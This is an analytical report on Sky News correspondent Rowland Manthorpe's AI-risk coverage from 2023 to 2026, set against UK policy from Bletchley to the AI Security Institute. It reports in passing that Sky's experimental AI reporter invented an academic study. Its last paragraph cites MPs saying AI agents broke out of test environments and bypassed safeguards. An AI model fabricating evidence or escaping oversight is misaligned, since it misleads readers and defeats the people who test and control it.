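# How Rowland Manthorpe's reporting on AI risk changed, 2023 to 2025

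## Who Manthorpe is and who covered AI at Sky News in 2023

Rowland Manthorpe is technology correspondent at Sky News, a British television news channel that also publishes articles and podcasts. He joined in August 2018, more than four years before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made artificial intelligence a subject for the general news. Between 2023 and 2025, people in Britain argued about several dangers from AI. Some feared existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Others pointed to concrete harms, meaning damage already happening to identifiable people, such as fraud, fake images or bad advice from a chatbot. People also argued about jobs, disinformation and national security.

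Tracing how Manthorpe's reporting on AI changed requires dated work that is recognisably his. Such work is hard to identify for 2023 because several of his Sky News colleagues also covered AI, and some of Sky's most visible work on the subject was theirs. A plausible guess is that he started in early 2023 with the novelty of chatbots, turned to existential risk around the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park that November, and then moved on to security, economics and concrete harms. This guess needs testing because it roughly matches how government policy moved, and it is easy to assume that a correspondent's work followed the events of the day.

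### Manthorpe's career and his colleagues

Manthorpe began as a freelance writer for publications including the Guardian, the Observer, the Sunday Telegraph and The Atlantic, according to TV Newsroom, a website that profiles broadcast journalists. He became associate editor of WIRED UK, the British edition of the technology magazine, in October 2015 and senior editor in January 2018, then left for Sky seven months later. His speaker biography for the SXSW London festival, *Rowland Manthorpe*, credits him with exclusive stories about Google and Facebook at WIRED and with launching the magazine's first politics section. He has also worked in policy, co-written a novel and, in 2006, won the Ben Pimlott Prize for political writing.

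Manthorpe took the job four years after Sky created it for Tom Cheshire, another associate editor from Wired, who was responsible for all of the channel's technology coverage (Sky, 2014). By 2023 Manthorpe shared that coverage with others, and Sky's technology stories were often not his. Arthi Nachiappan, a former economics correspondent at The Times, was also a technology correspondent. Tom Clarke, the science and technology editor, covered Covid, climate and technology. He had joined Sky in 2021 after more than 17 years at the news producer ITN, where, according to TV Newsroom, he was science editor of ITV News and Channel 4 News.

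### Framing, and whose framing it is

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that a particular problem, cause or remedy stands out. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined it this way in 1993. In passages reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, he lists four things that frames do: define a problem, including the harm it does and to whom; diagnose its causes; pass moral judgment on whoever or whatever caused it; and suggest remedies. Writers can make a fact stand out, or give it what Entman calls "salience", by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows. Framing also includes leaving things out, since attention to one aspect draws readers away from the others.

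Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. One reporter might present this as a product fault, which makes the company the cause and regulation the likely remedy. Another might present it as an early sign that nobody fully controls these systems, in which case the remedy might be to slow their development. Every sentence in both reports could be true. The journalism scholar Rodrigo Zamith makes the related point in *Framing Theory* that reporters who stick to facts still have to connect them. Describing a reporter's framing is therefore not an accusation of bias.

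Several people shape a news report, so it matters whose framing it is. Reporters partly choose their own stories, but editors also assign stories and turn others down. A reporter who quotes a scientist's fear of extinction evidently thought it worth airing, but may not share it. Editors and producers usually write the headlines and programme titles. The reporter's own stated opinion is the best evidence of what the reporter thinks, but it is also the rarest, because British rules require broadcast news to be impartial.

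In June 2023, Beth Rigby, Sky's political editor, interviewed the computer scientist Wendy Hall about the future of AI. According to the University of Southampton's *Beth Rigby interviews Dame Wendy Hall on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hall discussed both possible long-term dangers and practical ways of dealing with disinformation in the short term. The interview is good evidence that Sky gave airtime to both concerns five months before the summit, but not of what Rigby, let alone Manthorpe, thought about either.

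Programme titles need the same care. Clarke was the guest when the Sky News Daily, the channel's podcast, took up the government's plans for regulating AI, in an episode that the producers called Sky News' *Is AI becoming too clever?*. He discussed the benefits and pitfalls of the technology with the presenter, Sally Lockwood, who also spoke to Catherine Breslin, a machine learning scientist who helped to develop Amazon's Alexa. The published description raises the question of whether people can keep AI under control. It also gives the government's own reasons for acting, which were more cheerful: ministers wanted the public to trust a technology that they hoped would help the economy. A title in the form of a question can bring up an alarming possibility without anyone having to assert it, and nothing suggests that Clarke wrote this one. (The episode's listing is undated. The description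 would fit the white paper on AI regulation that the government published in March 2023, but ministers had also set out plans in 2022.)

### Clarke's AI reporter

Clarke also produced Sky's most elaborate piece of AI journalism that year. On 6 July 2023, Sky (2023) announced that it had built an "AI reporter" to test whether generative AI, which produces text and images, could do a journalist's job. Clarke made it with Kris Fagerlie, a Norwegian coder and YouTuber, using ChatGPT and other publicly available software.

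The team set up two "agents" that ran on the same language models but had different standing instructions, one as a reporter and the other as an editor. Asking ChatGPT to write a news story would have been easy, but Clarke told TVBEurope, a trade publication for broadcasters, that it would not have been much of a test of journalism. A web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, gathered material from chosen news sites and fed it to ChatGPT. The reporter agent generated a story idea from this material, and the editor agent critiqued its relevance, timeliness and news value. The two went back and forth for several rounds and produced eight pitches in about 20 minutes.

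The system then took one pitch forward, researched it and looked for experts to interview. Without human help, the editor agent wrote a request for a picture and sent it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For the television version, the team sent a few minutes of footage to a Californian company that makes artificial presenters. The footage showed Hanna Schnitzer, a Sky producer, reading Clarke's old scripts. The project took about a month and produced a 300-word article and a 90-second television report. Staff did much of the work themselves, including pasting the script into the presenter software and doing most of the video editing. At times, five people were in the room trying to get it all to work.

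Some of the output impressed Clarke. The following week he told the trade journalist Charlotte Tobitt, in *Sky News identifies the major ‘red flag’ around AI-powered news reporting*, that the television script read much like one of his own. He also said the system was better than he had expected at finding real experts with university posts and working out their email addresses, though it sometimes got these wrong. The bigger problem was that the quality varied from one run to the next and some of the output was false.

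In the worst example, the system produced a pitch suggesting that spilling milk might make highways safer. It appeared to have merged a report of a milk lorry crashing on the M6 motorway with stories about the environment, and it invented an American academic study in which spilled milk bound grit together and improved the road surface. Clarke was worried by how plausible the reasoning sounded. He thought this kind of falsehood was more dangerous than open bias, because language models produce whatever seems to satisfy the request, and a science journalist could be taken in.

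It is unclear whether the invented study appeared in the article Sky presented as the experiment's result. Sky said in its announcement that the AI reporter fabricated expert evidence "for its piece", which suggests the study was in the published article. But Tobitt reported that the pitch that went forward was about heatwaves and public health, while the fabricated study belonged to the milk story. The two accounts may describe different runs of the software. The experiment does show that the system could write a convincing story based on made-up evidence.

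Accounts of the experiment differed more in emphasis than in fact. Sky's announcement presented it as a question of whether AI could replace journalists, and Clarke concluded there that "my job is safe for now". Press Gazette, the trade publication that ran Tobitt's interview, put the "red flag" about accuracy in its headline. The Sky News podcast episode *Could AI make this podcast?* returned to employment, and its producers' description opens with fears that companies will replace staff with computers. In it, Lockwood spoke to Clarke and Fagerlie about building the system and to Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford academic who studies AI and work, about how people's tasks might change. Clarke, judging the models of mid-2023, was fairly calm about job losses. He told TVBEurope that the amount of human help his robot had needed gave some indication of how many jobs AI would really replace in the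 short term, and he told Tobitt that AI was "a very long way" from the awareness of the world that a reporter needs.

Clarke said the idea for the story came out of a newsroom discussion. Tobitt reports that Clarke had some misgivings when it was first put to him, because he thought his bosses might be asking him to make himself redundant.

This timing doesn't fit the three-stage account well. In June 2023, Hall talked about both long-term dangers and disinformation in a single interview, and in July, before the summit, work and reliability were prominent subjects at Sky. Across the channel, the supposed stages therefore overlapped from early on. This evidence comes from a handful of programmes rather than a proper sample of Sky's output, so it shows little about the proportion of coverage each subject received.

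### The Bletchley Park summit

Nachiappan was the technology correspondent the Sky News Daily spoke to in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, brought governments and technology companies to Bletchley Park and 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of AI. In the episode, *Just how risky is artificial intelligence?*, Lockwood first discussed the risks with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had long warned about the loss of human control over AI. Nachiappan then joined from Bletchley to talk about the summit's purpose and what Sunak hoped to get out of it. Going by the episode's description, it was mainly Russell who explained how dangerous AI was, while Nachiappan covered the politics.

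Sky's political staff were there too. Sunak closed the summit with a 40-minute public conversation with Elon Musk at Lancaster House in London, and The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Sam Coates, Sky's deputy political editor, calling it "one of the maddest events I've ever covered". Coates also complained that the prime minister asked softball questions. This is a rare case of a Sky journalist openly giving his own opinion, but the opinion is about political theatre, not whether AI is dangerous. The same article opens with a familiar symbol, saying Musk warned of "Terminator-style robots", but the words it quotes from him are about a robot that can follow people anywhere and might one day receive a bad software update. The film reference may have been Musk's or the magazine's.

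Manthorpe's name does not appear in any of this material, so none of it can count as his. A Sky story is evidence about him only if it carries his byline or names him as a speaker. Sky News' *Search engine wars* (2023), a podcast of 10 February about Microsoft's new AI search engine, qualifies because its description names him as the guest. That episode on chatbots, the July experiment on jobs and the November episode on risk involved three different people, each with a different brief: Manthorpe, Clarke and Nachiappan respectively. Without the rule, the three pieces could easily be mistaken for the work of one correspondent growing steadily more serious about AI.

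It is not known whether Manthorpe also covered the summit. Searches found no dated article, broadcast or podcast on it under his name, but this is weak evidence that he didn't cover it, because they returned none of Sky's own article pages, where a byline would appear, and did not cover all of its podcasts from late 2023. Nachiappan and Coates are not a complete list of the Sky staff who worked on the summit, and a rolling news channel would normally assign several reporters to an event of that size, so he may well have been one of them. Still, according to the three-stage account, existential risk should have dominated his reporting that month, and his colleagues' coverage cannot show whether it did.

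## What Manthorpe's own articles and broadcasts say

Three dated pieces on AI carry Manthorpe's name: a podcast from February 2023, an article from November 2025 and another podcast from April 2026. Only the article provides his own words at any length. For the podcasts, this report relies on the short notes Sky's producers published with each episode, which give the subject and guests but not what anyone said. The 2026 podcast also came out after the period this report covers, so it is evidence only of his later work.

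### The Bing podcast, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology built in, hoping to win users from Google. The Sky News Daily covered the relaunch in a 20-minute episode on 10 February, presented by Niall Paterson. According to Sky News's notes, Manthorpe's job was to explore what Bing's chatbot could do. Jeff Dalton, a computer scientist, joined to discuss whether it could change how people search.

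The notes don't mention danger, anyone to blame for it, or a remedy. The producers presented the story as a commercial contest, with the subtitle "Battle of the chatbots". This loosely fits the guess that Manthorpe began with the novelty of chatbots, but he could have discussed their mistakes in the twenty-minute episode, since producers don't list everything a guest brings up. On 16 February, six days after the episode, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for him. Before that, a reporter had less reason to dwell on how the product might misbehave.

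### March 2023 to October 2025

Searches found no dated article or broadcast by Manthorpe on AI from the next 32 months. Those on the Chinese company DeepSeek, the government's AI plan, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, cyberattacks, AI investment, chatbot harms and fake images found nothing under his name, and they had the same limits as the searches on the Bletchley summit, which also found nothing. It would be surprising if a technology correspondent had covered none of these subjects, so the searches probably missed his work.

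Most of the material found was Clarke's. On 30 March 2023, Sky News released the podcast in which he discussed AI regulation, so its subject was very likely that month's white paper. He was also the guest for Sky News' *What 2023 has taught us about... science and technology* (2023), in which he and Paterson treated the rise of AI as the technology story of the year. Clarke and his colleague Nicole Johnston later presented Sky News' *What is DeepSeek and how is it disrupting global tech?*, a video about the Chinese chatbot that alarmed Wall Street.

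Manthorpe was missing from the Daily's AI coverage in January 2025 because there was hardly any, which is a small reason not to read much into his absence. The government published its AI plan on the 13th, and American technology shares fell sharply over DeepSeek on the 27th. Sky News lists an episode of the podcast for every weekday from 6 to 29 January, and none was about either event. The episode on the 13th was about Rachel Reeves and the cost of government borrowing, and the one on the 27th was about the anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz. The closest to an AI episode was on the 14th, when Clarke and Mickey Carroll, a colleague on Sky's science and technology team, discussed Meta's decision to drop third-party fact-checking.

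### "Bigger than COVID?", November 2025

The only substantial text is *Bigger than COVID?* (Manthorpe, 2025), published on 29 November. This is the Coast, a local radio station in Yorkshire, carried the article on its website with his byline and a credit to Sky News. Manthorpe considers how important AI will turn out to be, and opens with evidence on both sides. He writes that people are losing the ability to tell AI's text, music and images from human work "at an alarming rate", but that AI systems also make things up and misunderstand instructions. He calls them "brilliant as toys but incompetent as assistants". He says it is hard to know from this distance whether AI is the most important technology since the iPhone or since the industrial revolution.

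He then turns to benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. Google's Gemini 3 had broken records across the board the week before, but Manthorpe thinks benchmarks are too narrow to be a reliable guide. His main source, Marc Warner, a former physicist who runs the British AI company Faculty, advises looking at the overall trend instead of individual scores. Warner describes that trend as "a very strong exponential".

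#### Warner's comparison with the pandemic

In an exponential trend, a quantity keeps doubling over equal periods of time. Warner describes living through one as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." He thinks governments were unprepared for this pattern in early 2020 and could be unprepared for it again with AI, because nobody has a proper plan.

Manthorpe spends several paragraphs on why Warner is worth listening to. In March 2020 Faculty was modelling patient data for the NHS, and Warner saw that infections were doubling faster than the government seemed to realise. He contacted his brother Ben, a data scientist in Downing Street, and late on 12 March the brothers explained this to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser. The country went into lockdown about ten days later. Cummings later told MPs he thought that without Marc Warner "thousands of people would be dead".

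This is good evidence that Warner can spot exponential growth early, but weaker evidence about AI, since Cummings was vouching for his judgment in an epidemic. Cases double in an epidemic because each infected person infects several others, and epidemiologists can estimate how long that will continue from the number of people still able to catch the disease. AI progress has no equivalent mechanism and depends on companies continuing to find more money, computing power and research ideas, so the main reason to expect more doublings is that there have been many already.

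Warner says AI would be "way bigger than COVID" if its growth continues and if it is good at as many things as it appears to be. He argues that the pandemic was temporary, whereas AI would permanently reshape "how everything operates".

#### What is doubling

Warner is referring to a trend from METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models. Manthorpe describes it as a comparison of humans and AI on software tasks that suggests AI is "doubling capacity every seven months". "Capacity" is imprecise, because METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

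METR's researchers set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each one succeeded. Models nearly always managed the tasks that people finished quickly and usually failed at the long ones, so the researchers could fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish or fail at them in minutes.

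The best model the researchers tested at that point, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might have sped up in 2024.

Warner thinks it likely that "there's at least another five years of this". Manthorpe doesn't calculate the result, but at one doubling every seven months, five years would bring about 8.6 doublings and make time horizons about 380 times as long. If a model could complete a one-hour task half the time at the start, models five years later could complete a 380-hour task half the time, which is more than nine weeks of full-time work.

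The same calculation shows what Warner means by "nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". Halfway through the five years, the horizon would have grown about 20-fold, to only a twentieth of its final figure. The last seven months would add half of that final figure. Someone who extended the chart in a straight line after two and a half years would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

The accuracy of a five-year forecast depends heavily on its estimate of the doubling rate. If horizons doubled every four months, five years would contain 15 doublings and produce a 33,000-fold increase. With one doubling a year, the increase would be 32-fold, about a thousandth as large. Horizons describe the length of tasks, and there is no agreed way to convert that into economic or social effects, so a 380-fold increase would not mean that AI was 380 times as useful or as dangerous.

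#### The caveats, and whose they are

Manthorpe himself notes that METR's data covers only software development and measures only whether a model has a 50% chance of success, which he thinks makes the data hard to generalise from.

The point about software is more damaging to Warner's argument because it bears directly on his second condition, that AI really is good at as many things as it seems to be. Software is an unusually favourable case because a program can often be run to see whether it works, which makes success easier to measure and gives AI developers a clear signal for training. Much other work has no such test, so the trend could continue exactly as Warner expects and still be weak evidence of how well AI would do at nursing or running a government department.

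The trend depends little on the 50% threshold. A tool that fails half the time is unsuitable for work that nobody checks, and when METR's researchers required 80% success, the horizons were several times shorter. But those shorter horizons had been doubling at a similar pace, so the stricter standard delays when models can handle a task of a given length without ending the exponential growth.

Warner also expects progress to stop eventually because companies will run out of energy to train their models. Continuing indefinitely, he says, would take more than "exists on the whole planet". Manthorpe reports this alongside the five-year estimate but gives no calculation connecting the two, so readers can't tell why the limit should be more than five years away and not, say, three. Warner accepts that there may be a speculative bubble in AI, but he doesn't think that would make the technology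 less important. He compares recent progress to going from the first aeroplane flight to something like Concorde in seven years.

#### Responsibility and remedy

The problem in the article is rapid change that arrives before anyone has prepared for it, and nobody is accused of causing a danger. The technology companies appear mainly as builders who will one day run short of power. If anyone has a duty to act, it is the government. Manthorpe asks whether it has a plan, and Warner's answer is milder than his warning. He says ministers are doing "a decent job" in the short term, welcomes their sovereign AI fund, and praises the AI Security Institute, which had taken that name in February. Warner doesn't quite say whether they have the plan he is asking for.

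In 2020 the pandemic warning led to a lockdown meant to stop the doubling, but Warner proposes nothing similar for AI. He wants people to think seriously about what will follow if the trend holds. He believes that "we will be able to manage it" with a real plan, but the article contains no details of such a plan.

#### Manthorpe's choices

Most of the claims in the article are Warner's, so Manthorpe's own framing has to be judged from how he handled them. He built the piece around Warner, who runs an AI company and so has some commercial interest in people believing that AI matters a great deal. The only other person he quotes is Cummings, who praises Warner. He includes no comment from METR, from a researcher who doubts the trend or from a minister. But Manthorpe put the failures of current AI near the top, added the software and 50% caveats himself, and told readers that "huge uncertainty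 surrounds even the best forecasts". His last line says only that there "might be a lot more to come". He seems to have found Warner's argument worth taking seriously without fully adopting it.

The headline refers to "the graph that explains why AI is going to be so huge", as if that outcome were settled. Warner's prediction is conditional, and Manthorpe calls the outcome uncertain. An editor may well have written the headline.

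This article fits poorly with the three-stage account, which would have Manthorpe writing about security, economics and concrete harms by late 2025. Economics does appear, in the remark about a bubble. But the article describes no victim of fraud or bad chatbot advice, and the sentence about telling AI's output from human work is not followed by an example of anyone being deceived. The only reference to security is a mention of an institute that investigates "technical risks". The scale of the concern is closer to that of the Bletchley summit, yet neither Manthorpe nor Warner raises extinction or the loss of human control. Warner worries about a permanent upheaval in society that people could manage if they prepared for it.

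### The Mythos podcast, April 2026

Manthorpe's next dated appearance was about a specific danger, the use of AI for hacking. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because in testing it had proved exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

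Sky News' *Why the dangers of Mythos AI may be a myth* (2026), a 15-minute episode of the Sky News Daily, covered the decision on 22 April. Manthorpe was the only guest named. The producers wrote in the episode notes that he and Paterson would discuss the potential dangers and how safe the UK was. They also asked whether the day had come when AI could change the world, or whether the "scare stories" were a myth. The notes don't attribute either answer to Manthorpe, and the title, which puns on the model's name, can't be taken as his opinion.

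In the Bing episode in 2023, Manthorpe's brief was to explain what a search engine could do. In 2026 it was to discuss what harm might come from a model that its own developer had called dangerous. Almost any correspondent's brief would have changed in the same way, given the difference between the products.

The doubt in the title was respectable at the time. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable and that the evidence for a "step change" was lacking. But his argument doesn't quite make the dangers a myth. If smaller models could hack just as well, the danger was already more widespread than Anthropic's decision implied, and withholding one model would do little to contain it.

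## UK government documents from the 2023 summit to the AI Security Institute

Official language on AI risk changed less between 2023 and 2025 than expected if Manthorpe's reporting followed government policy through the three supposed stages. In that case, ministers would have stressed existential risk around the Bletchley summit and moved on to security and the economy by 2025. But they were already warning about weapons, hacking and fraud before the summit opened. By early 2025 they were saying much more about economic growth, and they had taken bias out of the remit of the institute that tests AI models.

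### Sunak's warning, October 2023

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, made the case for the summit six days before it opened. In the speech's well-known comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Sunak was quoting a statement signed earlier that year by hundreds of AI experts, who asked the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside those two dangers.

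Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists could use it, and that it could help criminals with cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He left extinction and losing control of AI altogether until last, placing loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted to act anyway because the consequences would be so serious, and because many of the companies building AI were giving the same warning.

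Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the summit, thought Sunak had trouble balancing these messages. He cited a sardonic British headline in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. According to the headline, Sunak had told people not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. It did not mention that Sunak put weapons, terrorism and fraud first.

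Sunak's answer to these risks was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models and study risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. That wording became important 16 months later, when the government renamed the institute.

### The declaration and the roundtables

On 1 November, the governments at the summit agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It created no legal obligations. The signatories saw the main dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", meaning that a system might not do what people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. The declaration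 does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The signatories also described bias, privacy and fairness as "critically important" issues.

The word "existential" does appear, in two senses, in the notes of that day's roundtables, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk". Those models needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. But the group thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and it raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. The group on AI's effects on society used the word for something already happening, an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

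The roundtable on misuse was more definite about present danger, finding that models of GPT-4's generation made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Britain published these notes as chair of the summit, not as its own policy, so they are evidence of what participants discussed. Security was still one of the summit's main subjects, and in the notes it was the more immediate worry. This fits Martin's recollection that "doomer-ism", his word for the existential-risk view, dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all".

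The most practical result came on the second day, when governments and companies agreed on testing models before release. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the agreement to MPs the following week, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks, though in theory they could withdraw the next day. Clifford said companies could not adequately test for national security risks themselves because they lacked knowledge of the worst cyber and biological threats.

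### The complaint about present harms

Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that its agenda was "overly focused" on remote existential risks and that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wanted attention for people fired "by algorithm", treated unfairly over a loan because of their postcode, or subjected to discredited forms of predictive policing. They also objected that the workers and communities most affected had been left out.

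Some Conservatives shared the concern about jobs. Kuszynski (2023) argued in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the website ConservativeHome, that the focus on frontier AI drew attention away from unemployment and inequality. She cited a Goldman Sachs report that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in a London speech, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm (CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*).

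Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, answered these complaints before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. Mian said people had "massively oversold" the division between groups concerned with present risks and those concerned with existential ones. Clifford agreed that bias was a safety risk but denied that the summit had excluded it. He described a demonstration by the new institute in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class.

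This was a good answer on bias but a weak one on employment, since job losses do not appear in any of the eight roundtable summaries. Clifford also conceded that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether unequal economic effects counted as a safety issue. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that the US government was already drawing up detailed requirements for uses of AI such as tenant screening, and asked where the British equivalents were. Mian replied that existing regulators were using their powers, and that the government saw no need yet for an AI bill.

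### The AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and within days the new government asked Clifford, who had helped to run Sunak's safety summit, to write a plan for AI. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025), published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations and is the document most associated with Labour's turn towards growth. Clifford wanted at least 20 times as much public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, special zones where developers could build data centres quickly, and much wider use of AI in public services and business. He also wanted the state to support British companies at the frontier, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

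Keir Starmer, the prime minister, promised that day to take forward all 50 proposals. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), however, the UK government only partially agreed with two of them, which were to create a set of copyright-cleared British media for training AI and to attract foreign graduates through the immigration system. On reforming copyright law, it only noted that it had launched a consultation.

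Sunak had told the Royal Society that it would be easy to give a speech about AI's opportunities, but that he owed the public one about its dangers. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, focused mostly on the opportunities, opening with a prison officer whom doctors had treated for a stroke with the help of AI. He praised the previous government for creating the safety institute but said, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market." He argued that people too often missed a huge opportunity because they feared a small risk, and that the "far bigger risk" was that other countries would leave Britain behind.

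The plan still had a section on safety. Clifford recommended that the government continue to fund and expand the AI Safety Institute, including its research on how society could withstand AI's effects, and invest in tools for checking whether AI systems work as their makers claim. The UK government responded that it would consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. If it had done both, Labour would have gone further on regulation than Sunak, despite Starmer's talk of growth. But Starmer also said he would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", which was close to Sunak's position.

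### The refusal to sign in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to Bletchley, ended on 11 February 2025 with a declaration that Britain and the United States declined to sign. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries signed, including France, China and India, and pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

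JD Vance, the American vice-president, had just told delegates in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, so many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said it was hard to tell what in the declaration the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal to sign could damage Britain's credibility on safety, while the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed it, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

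Five months later, Twycross (2025), a junior minister answering a fellow peer's question, repeated both objections almost word for word. The security objection is believable, since ministers put "security" in the institute's name three days after the refusal. But neither the original statement nor Twycross's letter gives any wording that would have persuaded Britain to sign, so it is unclear how much the American position mattered.

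### Did the renaming change the institute's work?

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would have a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. A separate unit, Sovereign AI, was responsible for the agreement, but Anthropic said it would also continue to work with the institute.

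Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". But the press release also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2025) disputed the claim of continuity. He wrote that the institute was no longer watching for harms to society and no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control, and he linked the change to a wish to fall in line with Donald Trump. Birtwistle told him the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. The AI Now Institute (2025), in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. This goes further than the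 press release, which describes the partnership as a way to assess risks.

On security, the record mostly supports Hogarth. The dangers in the 2025 press release were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which Sunak had named in October 2023. The Bletchley testing agreement was also largely about national security. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a critic who wanted the institute to promote the use of AI, also saw continuity. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the government was "doubling down" on its existing focus on narrow risks.

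The claim of continuity fails on bias. Sunak had included bias in the institute's remit when he announced it, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeated the commitment. The institute had invited grant applications on the subject, and Clifford had used its demonstration of class bias to rebut the charge that the summit ignored present harms. Yet in a written statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team "have always focused on". He said other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on checking AI systems. The government had moved the subject out of its best-known AI body without abandoning it.

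Meyer had reason to ask about loss of control, because the press release does not mention it. Kyle (2025) addressed it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the science committee. He cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this possibility. So loss of control remained in the official account of the institute's mission, though with much less prominence than weapons and crime. None of these documents gives the number of researchers working on each risk before and after February 2025, which would be the best test of Kyle's promise that the work would not change.

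### The government's position in late 2026

The promised legislation had still not arrived when Warner praised the institute in Manthorpe's November 2025 article, nor had it arrived a year later. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), using both of the words that the renaming had seemed to set against each other. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quoted a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". Days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree on how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover.

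Ministers then sought new powers in a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that an added clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The government had no statutory power to obtain access to models, for instance, so its testers still depended on companies' cooperation, as they had in 2023. The committee also wrote that AI agents had recently "broken out of test environments" and bypassed safeguards. In 2023, by contrast, the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had described AI systems as relatively easy to control.

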